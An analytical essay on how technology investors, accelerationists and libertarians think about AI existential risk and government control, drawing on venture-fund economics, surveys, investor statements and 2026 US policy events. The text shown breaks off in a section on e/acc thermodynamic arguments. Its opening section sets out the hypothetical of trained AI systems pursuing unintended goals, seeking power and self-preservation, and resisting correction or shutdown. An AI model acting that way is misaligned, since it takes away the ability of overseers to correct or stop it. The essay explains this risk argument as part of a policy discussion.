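# Tech investors, libertarians and AI existential risk: what they believe, and whether advocates should address them or the public

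## The groups, the risk and the forms of government control

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI kills all humans or permanently takes control of the future from them. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who finance AI think the danger is imaginary. Others accept that it exists but expect government attempts to control it to do more harm. Much of the opposition to government control comes from technology investors, from accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and from libertarians, who want narrow limits on what government may do. These groups overlap but argue from different premises, and some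 of their members fear AI as much as anyone does.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

The argument begins with how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A program adjusts billions of numbers in the system until its outputs score well on a vast body of examples, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the system will act in a situation unlike its training. Suppose that training yields a system that plans towards a goal its makers did not intend. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and a system that is switched off cannot achieve any. Researchers therefore expect systems with very different goals to develop the same intermediate aims, including self-preservation, a pattern they call instrumental convergence. If the system also surpasses people at planning, persuasion and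 science, people may lose the ability to correct it or shut it down. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited computer scientists, both warn that such machines could endanger civilisation.

Other experts reject one step or another. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in urge to preserve itself, and puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, puts it at 99%. Field (2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers to find out why estimates differ so widely, and reported the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers clustered into two outlooks. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that its owners can turn off. The other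 saw future AI as an agent, closer to a new species than to software, that will develop drives for self-preservation and control on its own.

About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Field also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people more worried, but it could just as easily be that people who find the subject alarming go on to read about it. The result therefore doesn't show that explaining the ideas would persuade doubters. The sample was also limited, since only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field wrote to replied, and most of the safety researchers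 came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

### How a venture fund works

A tech investor funds technology companies for a share of ownership. Most of the investors relevant here are partners in venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young private companies and hope to sell them years later at a much higher price. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families provide most of the money, through a fund that typically runs for about ten years. The partners choose the companies. They commonly charge an annual fee of around 2% of the fund and keep 20% of any profit. They make that profit at an "exit", when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up's shares begin trading on a stock exchange.

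Most start-ups disappoint, so a fund's returns depend on very few of them, a pattern investors call a power law. For example, a $100 million fund might buy 20 stakes at $5 million each. Suppose twelve companies fail, seven return the original stake and one returns 50 times its stake. The fund collects $35 million from the seven and $250 million from the one, or $285 million in all. Leaving the annual fee aside, the partners keep $37 million of the $185 million profit, and the outside investors receive the rest of the proceeds, $248 million. If the one successful company had failed too, the fund would have lost $65 million.

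A fund can lose no more than the purchase price of a stake, while its possible gain has no ceiling. If a new regulation caused two of the seven middling companies to fail, the fund in the example would collect $10 million less. If the regulation halved the value of the one great success, the fund would collect $125 million less. A partner therefore has a strong financial reason to resist rules aimed at the largest and most advanced companies, which are the rules that people worried about extinction most often propose. In a catastrophe, the fund would lose only its stake, and everyone else would bear the rest of the loss. We can tell from these incentives which beliefs are profitable, but not what a given partner sincerely believes.

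By 2026 the few large successes had either started as AI companies or become them. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the trade association of American venture investors, counted $412.7 billion of US venture deals in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. AI companies received $355.9 billion of it, or 86%. SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI, went public at $1.7 trillion. The *Venture Monitor*'s analysts expected that listing and the upcoming listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to together create more value than all exits by US venture-backed companies since 2000. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) put AI's share over the first nine months slightly lower, at 82.7% of $515.8 billion.

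### Accelerationists, libertarians and the people who fit neither stereotype

An accelerationist holds that society should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. The best-known current is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose supporters expect unrestricted technological progress to solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change, and who call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote what many readers treat as its manifesto in 2023. (An older accelerationism, which grew out of French philosophy of the 1970s, sought to intensify capitalism in order to transform society, and has little to do with AI policy.)

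Libertarians believe that government may use force only to protect people and property, or at least hold a strong presumption against regulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes a family of views with different foundations. Robert Nozick and Murray Rothbard reasoned from individual rights. In a common version of that approach, people own themselves, and nobody may use force against someone who has violated no one's rights. Other libertarians, such as the legal scholar Richard Epstein, favour strong property rights because of the results they expect from them. Evidence that an AI regulation would save lives is directly relevant to libertarians who care about results, but it may not persuade those who believe in absolute rights.

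People's jobs and political labels do not determine what they think about the risk. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, is an investor who fears AI. Fortune (2020) traced his fear to his early investment in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. The notes to *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, date it to around 2009, before DeepMind existed, when Tallinn read the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, and found them extremely persuasive. Tallinn has since invested in nearly 180 start-ups, including about half a dozen laboratories that do fundamental AI research, Anthropic among them. His stated purpose is to support the teams most likely to make AI safe and to have a say where others might take too much risk. But the same money also pays for the research he fears. An episode of the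 podcast Manifold compares humanity's prospects with those of the many species that humans have driven extinct.

A libertarian can support state regulation of AI without giving up libertarianism. Self-ownership includes a right to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prior restraint, which means using force to stop someone who is about to violate one's rights. A libertarian who believes that a company is about to expose everyone to a serious chance of death, without their consent, can defend regulation on the same ground as disarming a man who is aiming a gun at a crowd. It is harder to decide how likely and how imminent the harm must be. Critics of self-ownership point out that, taken strictly, it would forbid letting a harmless speck of pollution drift onto a neighbour, and defenders reply that a sensible version tolerates minor intrusions. Whether AI development is more like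 the aimed gun or the speck depends on the size of the risk, and political philosophy offers no way to estimate that.

Accelerationists can be happy with state subsidy, because they want speed and governments can add it by paying for research, buying products or building power stations. The investors' trade association is not an accelerationist body, but its policy page in the *Venture Monitor* shows how easily support for subsidy combines with opposition to regulation. The association singled out as critical a law that restores federal research grants to small companies through 2031, which the companies receive without giving up ownership. On the same page, it described a federal bill that would temporarily block state AI laws as central for start-ups. It is therefore a mistake to expect such people to oppose government in general.

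### Forms of government control

"Regulation" covers such different measures that a person may welcome one and oppose another. The table orders them roughly from lightest to heaviest, by how much decision-making power each moves from the company to the state.

| Form | What the government does | Familiar example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Orders companies to publish or report facts, such as test results and accidents | Ingredient lists on food |
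| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm they have caused | Lawsuits over faulty cars |
| Outside audits | Requires independent examiners to check a company's claims | Audits of company accounts |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity until officials approve it | New medicines |
| Pause or ban | Forbids an activity for a time, or for good | Bans on nuclear tests |
| State ownership | Takes over the companies, or does the work itself | The wartime atomic bomb project |

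Disclosure leaves every choice about the product with the company and relies on customers, journalists and officials to react to what they learn. Liability also leaves the choice with the company but makes it pay if a bad choice causes harm. Liability appeals to many libertarians because a court acts only after somebody has suffered a wrong, and some would sooner accept it than a disclosure rule that burdens careful and careless companies alike. The ranking therefore need not match any one person's preferences. Liability is especially weak against existential risk because no company can pay for damage larger than its assets, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

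Audits give people outside the company part of the judgement, and their force depends on who picks the auditor and what happens after a bad finding. Licensing requires a company to show that its product is safe enough before going ahead, whereas the lighter forms let it proceed unless someone shows a problem. That suits a danger that society could not repair afterwards, but it also lets officials delay or refuse products that would have done no harm, and it favours companies that can afford a long application. In mid-2026, according to the trade association's policy page, the Trump administration preferred voluntary coordination to licensing.

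In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to halt the development of more powerful systems for six months, a pause that would stop careful and careless developers alike. In *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, the futurist writer Chace explained Tallinn's reasoning. Developers "summon" a model by training it on vast amounts of data and then "tame" it with human feedback, and a model may soon emerge that nobody can tame. The institute also wanted governments to use the pause to spend more on research into keeping AI systems under human control, and to strictly monitor and regulate the leading laboratories. Chace identified the loss of AI's benefits as one of the main reasons people oppose a pause. That loss grows with the length of the pause, so delaying a medical discovery by six months would do far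 less harm than delaying it indefinitely.

State ownership removes private developers. It would end the race between companies, at least within one country, but it would also give control of the most powerful systems to the government, the institution libertarians trust least.

People also disagree about which government should make the rules. Preemption is a federal rule that stops US states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. The Great American AI Act, the bill that the investors' association described, would have paired preemption with federal safeguards. Preemption can come with strict national rules, weak ones or none, so a person's view of it reveals little unless we know which national rules would come with it.

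### Three questions and a choice of audience

People arguing about AI policy often fail to separate three questions: whether the risk is real, whether government should act, and whether its action would help. Evidence from computer science bears on the first. The second is fundamentally about whether officials have the right to use force here, assuming it would work. The third is about institutions, for example whether regulators would understand the technology or whether developers would move abroad.

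People can combine the answers in many ways. A strict libertarian may believe that AI could kill everyone and still think the state has no right to forbid research that has injured nobody. An economist with no objection to regulation in principle may expect a licensing office to protect the biggest companies from competition without reducing the danger. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still support disclosure because reports are cheap to produce. New evidence of danger would not change the libertarian's or the economist's conclusion, because neither disputes the danger.

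In practice, the answers tend to be correlated. Field asked respondents when society should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists, and how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted such AI soon averaged 3.4 on the second question, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Believing that AI can always be turned off may lead people to want it sooner, or wanting it sooner may lead them to believe that it can be turned off. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

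People who want governments and companies to act on existential risk have limited money, time and credibility. Should they use these to persuade a small number of people with money, office or expertise (elite outreach), or to inform or mobilise the general population (public outreach)?

Investors, accelerationists and libertarians matter to that choice because of what their money and organisations support. Investors supply the capital that AI companies need to grow. Some also finance super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Libertarians have built think tanks, such as the Cato Institute (co-founded by Rothbard), that supply politicians with arguments. Technology fortunes also support the other side. Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential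 Risk at Cambridge University. One writer's essays persuaded Tallinn, who was wealthy and went on to help build a field, so elite outreach can achieve a lot when it works. But his case doesn't show how many other investors read the same essays and did not act on them.

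## What tech investors say about AI risk and what they do with their money

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of tech investors whether AI could end humanity, so nobody knows how many share Tallinn's fears. The closest surveys asked investors about milder harms, or asked other business people about extinction. The rest of the evidence is public statements by a few well-known individuals and what investors do with their money, which is easier to observe than what they believe.

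### Surveys of investors and company heads

Between September 2025 and February 2026, Reframe Venture, an organisation that promotes responsible investing, worked with the Project Liberty Institute and a network called ImpactVC to survey 56 venture investors. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90% saw major investment opportunities in "responsible" AI infrastructure, such as tools for checking and governing AI systems. 73% believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83% of those with more than five years of experience.

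The sample probably leans towards people who already cared about the subject. Reframe Venture used a year-end newsletter to invite any venture investor to fill in the anonymous questionnaire. It hoped to raise the number of responses from 50 to 100 within weeks, but finished with 56. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* lists topics including how firms examine a start-up before investing, how well they understand regulation and what their own backers expect of them, but does not list extinction.

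According to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, written by the survey's research lead, 84% of respondents worried that AI could disempower its human users. The article mentions disempowerment while discussing the problems businesses face when they adopt AI, not the existential risk of humanity losing control of its future.

Investors can also back a company that sells protection against a danger without believing in the danger themselves. They might fund a maker of burglar alarms, for example, because its customers expect burglaries and will pay for alarms. But an investor who thinks extinction is likely may see no investment opportunity, because no company sells a product that would reliably prevent it.

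Even the milder concern has changed few firms' practices. Only 14% of the respondents, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their checks before investing, according to UK Private Capital (2026), which discussed the same research. ImpactAlpha adds that uncertainty about what regulators would require frustrated investors more than the cost of complying did, so some might prefer a clear rule to years of argument about one.

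A year earlier, the institutions that invest in venture funds gave similar answers to a question that was also about returns. In *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025), 75% of the American and European institutions surveyed considered the harm that data and AI do to others a significant long-term investment risk.

Yale University polled 119 company heads at a meeting about whether AI could destroy humanity. Taylor (2023) covered the poll in June 2023 in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. According to Futurism, 8% thought AI could destroy humanity within five years, another 34% thought it could do so within ten, and 58% were not worried. The respondents led companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, and the sample was whoever attended that week. The poll shows that some heads of large businesses think extinction is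 possible, but it is not evidence of what venture investors thought then or think now.

### Technology founders and regulation

The best survey of a related group, technology founders and chief executives, is older and much more rigorous. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018) reports a February 2017 survey of founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 people, and 691 responded (16%). They excluded those who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, then asked the rest which of four combinations of policies came closest to their view. They put the same question to political donors and the general public.

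| Preferred combination | Technology founders and CEOs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly; tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Do not regulate tightly; tax the wealthy | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly; do not tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
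| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Nearly four in five founders opposed tight regulation, but most of them also wanted to tax people like themselves. Few were libertarians. Only 23.5% agreed that they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing except defence and police, compared with 43.8% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans in the general public.

Broockman and colleagues then tested whether the founders were just protecting their own industry. They asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's practice and 96% approved of the florists', although most of the public thought the florists' practice was unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil,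 and the gap was no larger for technology products. Computer science students at Stanford, who had no companies to protect, already showed some of the same hostility to regulation. Self-interest may add to this opposition, but much of it seems to come from a general trust in markets, which people would still have if they sold all their AI shares.

Founders' opposition to regulation varied by industry. They were less inclined to agree that regulation does more harm than good when the question named banks (by half a point on a four-point scale) or drug companies (by 0.37 points). They may have associated those industries with real dangers, in which case evidence that AI is dangerous could also reduce their opposition to regulating it. But they may just have liked banks and drug companies less. The survey covered founders rather than the people who fund them, asked about taxis, drones and the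 firing of workers, and took place when 75.2% of respondents had supported Hillary Clinton for president. It therefore doesn't show how investors would vote on an AI law today.

### Statements by investors

In early September 2026, shortly before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public, people at the company warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. For the Axios article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked people in finance whether the warnings troubled them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, replied "No" and said the end of civilisation does not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said attention was on revenue because the companies had grown so fast.

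Singh also described how danger can attract investment. If AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, spending on it stops being optional, because companies and governments need AI to defend themselves. This is plausible for a danger such as hacking, where the buyer survives the attack and better software helps. It fails for extinction, because one system escaping control would be enough to cause it, and no customers would survive. Investors who treat the warnings as good news for sales must either be thinking of dangers like hacking or not believe in the risk of extinction.

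Others worried about consequences short of extinction. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the warnings would prompt the White House to take a share of the company at their expense. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, worried far less about the end of humanity than about a failure like the one at CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after a faulty software update. Two of the four people quoted are analysts, so the article is better evidence of what the financial industry discusses than of what venture partners privately fear.

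Some famous investors have been much more alarmed. Tallinn has called for a pause while holding shares in the companies that would have to stop. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and was about to co-found OpenAI, said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The Obsolete Newsletter, which collected such remarks in December 2024, compared this with a November 2023 interview in which Altman no longer expected humanity to go extinct. He may have changed his mind as he learned more about the technology, but by then he also had regulators and shareholders to consider, so the earlier remark was probably less guarded.

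Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and now an investor, spoke in May 2023 of an existential risk from AI, meaning very many people harmed or killed. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, he worried mainly about people misusing AI rather than systems escaping control, and by late 2024 he wanted the United States to race China to build more advanced systems. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and an investor in many start-ups, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Marc Andreessen rejected the danger altogether in his 2023 essays. His business partner Ben Horowitz said in July 2024 that nobody had built anything on the way to sentience. That does not answer the usual argument for AI risk, because a system can pursue a harmful goal without being sentient.

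In September 2026 two prominent financiers from outside venture capital joined those alarmed about AI. The head of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, called AI a genuine threat to human survival, as McIntyre reported in *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (2026). Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, hoped that a market crash would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from going public, for humanity's benefit, according to International Business Times UK's *Big Short's Michael Burry Hopes Markets Crash to Stop 'Skynet IPO'* (2026). (Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.) Burry may also have a financial motive, since an investor who bets on falling prices can profit from a crash.

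The list shows that wealthy investors disagree about extinction. But journalists report striking remarks and ignore investors who have said nothing, so counting the names is a poor way to estimate how many are on each side.

### Why belief in extinction need not change an investment

Suppose an investor can buy either a stake in an AI company that will return 5 times the purchase price or a broad share index that will return 1.5 times. The investor then comes to believe that there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that makes every asset worthless. The expected value of the AI stake falls to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and that of the index to 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the AI stake is still 3.33 times as good as the index. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the values fall to 2.5 and 0.75, and the ratio is the same.

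The conclusion holds even for investors who dislike ordinary financial risk. A cautious investor may value the second million less than the first, and may reject the AI stake because the company could fail. But if every portfolio is equally worthless after a catastrophe, the investor should choose whichever is best in the worlds where people survive. In this sense, existential risk is hard to hedge, as Peck concludes. A hedge has to gain value when the feared event happens, and nobody can collect on a bet that pays out after extinction.

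Unlike extinction, a danger that affects only AI companies lowers the stake's expected return relative to the index. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government bans the company's product, which would make the stake worthless but leave the index unchanged. The stake's expected value falls to 4.5 while the index's stays at 1.5, so the ratio drops from 3.33 to 3. A CrowdStrike-style failure has the same effect. Someone who cares only about relative returns should therefore worry more about a ban than about an equally probable extinction, which may help explain why so many investors seem more afraid of the government than of the technology.

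The example assumes that catastrophe is equally likely whether AI companies thrive or fail. But an AI takeover requires very capable AI, which would also make the shares valuable. Suppose the stake has an even chance of returning 10 times the investment or nothing, for an average of 5 times, and the 10% chance of catastrophe falls entirely within the successful half. The stake then has a 40% chance of paying 10 times, so its expected value is 4, against 1.35 for the index, and the ratio falls to about 3. The index becomes the better purchase only if the overall chance of catastrophe exceeds about 41%, when more than four out of five successes would end in disaster.

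*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a formal model of share prices. (Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents produced the rest.) In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to an ordinary household, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter. The dividends of AI companies grow to 3.2 times their previous level, and those of other companies to 1.2 times. A household that fears losing its income to AI therefore has a reason to buy AI shares as partial insurance. If the chance of such an advance is 1% in each period, the household pays roughly twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. If some of the advances cause extinction, the insurance pays out less often and the extra price shrinks.

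Belief in extinction should have a greater effect on how much people save. Money put aside for 2050 is useless to someone who dies in 2040, so a person who expects a catastrophe has a reason to spend now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that if many people became unwilling to save, borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Faster growth would also raise interest rates, because people who expect to be rich later want to borrow today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that inflation-adjusted interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong about it. But low rates don't show what venture partners believed, because partners invest money that pension funds and universities have already decided to save.

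Two further assumptions matter more for ethics than for finance. The first is that one investor's money barely changes the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the $355.9 billion US investors put into AI companies in the first half of 2026 raised the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, with every dollar contributing equally. A fund that withheld $10 million would then have reduced the chance by about 1.4 in a million, which is far too little to affect its own returns but would avoid about 11,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. If other investors replaced nine of every ten dollars withheld, about 1,100 expected deaths would be avoided, and if they replaced all of it, none would be. Investors who compete for stakes in a sought-after company can expect others to replace most of their money. That defence is weaker for someone who funds an unfashionable laboratory that nobody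 else would support.

The second assumption is that the investor counts only financial return. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) objects to this arrangement, in which a small number of companies and investors capture the gains from AI and leave the public to bear the risk. An investor who cares about those 11,000 people might refuse a profitable deal, or might invest in order to influence the company, as Tallinn says he does. The arithmetic explains how someone can sincerely fear extinction and still buy AI shares, but it doesn't justify the purchase. Advocates could therefore convince an investor of the danger without changing where the money goes.

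### Money for AI and for AI safety

In 2026, investors kept putting most of their money into AI companies while several of those companies' leaders continued to describe the technology as potentially catastrophic. If the nine-month totals that Dominguez reported are comparable with the first-half figures, AI's share of US venture investment fell from 86% in the first half of the year to a little over two-thirds in the third quarter. A few very large deals can shift any quarter's figures, so the fall is weak evidence that investors had changed their minds.

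Companies that put safety first have raised money easily. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders dismiss fears of extinction. Its investors may have been paying for Sutskever's talent, safety or both. It is similarly unclear what motivates investors in Anthropic, which warns about AI and sells some of the most advanced systems.

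A few funds specialise in reducing the risks of AI. ImpactAlpha names ex/ante, which invests in tools for privacy, security and reliable information, and Juniper Ventures, which looks for companies that make AI secure and beneficial. These funds need companies with products that customers will buy. A bank will pay for software that stops an AI assistant from leaking its clients' data. Nobody has the same commercial reason to pay for research on whether a future system would resist being switched off, because the benefit goes to everyone, including those who paid nothing. Safety funds can therefore grow quickly while the work most relevant to extinction still depends on donations, governments and AI companies.

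Investors in a safety-minded company do not necessarily want it to accept losses for its principles. *Anthropic’s investors are not on the same page in Pentagon fight* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's backers disagreed with one another about its dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026. Six months later, days after the Axios article, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026). Even investors who think extinction is impossible have to wait longer for an exit if the head of the company, or the public, thinks it is possible.

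### The Little Tech Agenda and the alliance with Trump

The assumption that one investor hardly matters is least convincing in politics. If one fund refuses to invest in a company, a competing fund can supply the money, but a few people who help pass or defeat a law can change conditions for the whole industry.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) announced that their firm would take part in politics on behalf of technology start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". They described bad government policy as the greatest threat to these companies. They argued mainly that large companies use their influence to obtain complicated regulations that they can afford and new competitors cannot, a form of regulatory capture that leads to monopoly and stagnation. They promised to support politicians who favour start-ups and oppose those who do not, regardless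 of party or any other issue. The firm later funded this effort, in part through a super PAC called Leading the Future.

Their argument supports exempting small companies from expensive rules. It gives less reason to oppose a law that applies only to the few developers able to spend billions on a single system, since that would address much of their concern. A venture firm may still have a motive to oppose such a law, because its profits depend on a few small companies becoming giants.

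Later that month both men announced their support for Donald Trump. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length from a podcast in which they explained their reasons. They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of AI and cryptocurrency, and complained that they had tried and failed to meet President Biden, although they had met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. Trump, by contrast, had a three-hour dinner with them at his golf club in New Jersey, where they discussed his party's pledge to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety tests to the government. This is a disclosure requirement, the lightest of the forms of control described earlier.

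Horowitz reported that Trump had called AI "very scary" but said that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would be very bad for the world. Horowitz thought this more correct than the White House's complicated view. He thought governments should regulate AI only once something happens that requires it, and compared acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that nobody can control at 500 miles an hour. The comparison works for dangers that appear gradually, since people survive most car accidents and can write traffic laws afterwards, but not for an accident that nobody survives.

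Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt and despises the alliance, concludes that the two investors wanted access to power and used policy as a pretext. Their long passages about dinners and family visits suggest that access mattered to them. But access and policy are hard to separate, because people who want to change a policy prefer a politician who will meet them. Fast Company's *How Biden’s AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* reported at the time that Trump's allies were courting investors, including Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, by promising a hands-off approach. Trump's circle had already drafted an executive order that would have departed sharply from Biden's.

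At first the investors got what they wanted. Soon after returning to office, Trump signed an order intended to lighten AI regulation. David Sacks, a venture investor and Trump's new adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, stood beside him. The Information reports that Sacks answered "Absolutely" when Trump asked whether the order would put America at the forefront.

### The federal restrictions of June 2026

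By the summer of 2026 the same administration was restricting AI far more severely than Biden had. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that this was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off.

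The order came at a delicate time for shareholders because investors had recently valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion and the company had filed plans to go public, probably in the autumn, according to Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026). Later in June, the administration induced OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and pressed Meta to let officials examine its models in advance, according to reports Masnick cites.

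Fortune (2026) collected objections to the order. Critics said that earlier attempts to limit software exports, such as encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed, and that the order might drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, added that such unpredictable policy would make investors wonder whether American AI companies were a safe investment. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* accused the administration of hypocrisy for denouncing Biden's voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and then recreating them in a cruder form.

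Investors did not respond as a group. On 29 June Masnick wrote that Andreessen and Horowitz had said nothing in public, although two years earlier they had warned that Democrats would hold back powerful models. Masnick is a hostile critic, and his report is weak evidence because the two men could have objected privately, as a firm with friends in the White House has good reason to do. Their silence could also fit the Little Tech Agenda, since the order applied to one of the world's most valuable AI companies, not a start-up. It fits less well with Horowitz's principle that governments should wait for harm before they regulate.

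Amazon, another large investor in Anthropic, also seems to have helped bring about the restrictions. It has invested billions of dollars in the company, yet its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was reportedly the first to raise concerns about the new model with senior officials, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Officials also feared cyberattacks and unauthorised Chinese access. If the reports are right, Amazon's large stake did not stop its leadership from alerting the government to a danger, although that danger was hacking, which threatens Amazon's own business, and not extinction.

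The alliance had meanwhile lost its most prominent representative in the White House when Sacks left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a presidential council on science and technology. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described accelerationists' influence in the White House as declining. It also reported that critics of the administration's plans to test models before release feared that officials might use a licensing system to block models whose answers they considered "woke", or to extract favours from the companies.

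## The accelerationist case against slowing AI down

Accelerationists lost influence in the White House in 2026 but did not withdraw their arguments. They published most of them in 2022 and 2023, before companies sold AI agents that work for hours without supervision, so some of their claims can be checked against later events. Andreessen's firm still promotes his version. On 1 January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss Andreessen's manifesto.

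### The founding texts

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous user called Beff Jezos announced it and invited others to join, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and later founded the computing company Extropic. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Verdon recalls that physics had rescued him from the belief that nothing matters because the universe will eventually run down. He and a few friends, including another anonymous user, bayeslord, bonded over mocking AI safety researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good possible, some of whom work on AI risk). They saw both groups as part of a wider class of people who want to control everyone else. In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord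 derived the movement's principles from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Andreessen reached similar conclusions from economics. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that human intelligence produced medicine, art and almost everything else people value, so a technology that adds to it could improve all of them. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published four months later, argues that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. It concludes that growth must come from technology, because populations are beginning to shrink and natural resources are limited. The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign against technology and life, and its list of "patron saints" begins with Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

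All three men trust markets to guide AI. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value of their inventions, while everyone else receives the rest. If that is right, the public has a large interest in innovation. But a company may also bear only a small part of the harm it causes, as a venture fund would in a catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises accelerationists for wanting to manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. The system's failure to charge companies for the risks they impose on strangers is a better reason to reject it than its age.

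### The thermodynamic argument

When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction turns its energy into heat and slightly warms the table. The laws of motion would allow the table to cool down and throw the ball back along its path, but nobody ever sees this. Physicists can calculate how much less likely the reverse process is:

probability of the process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

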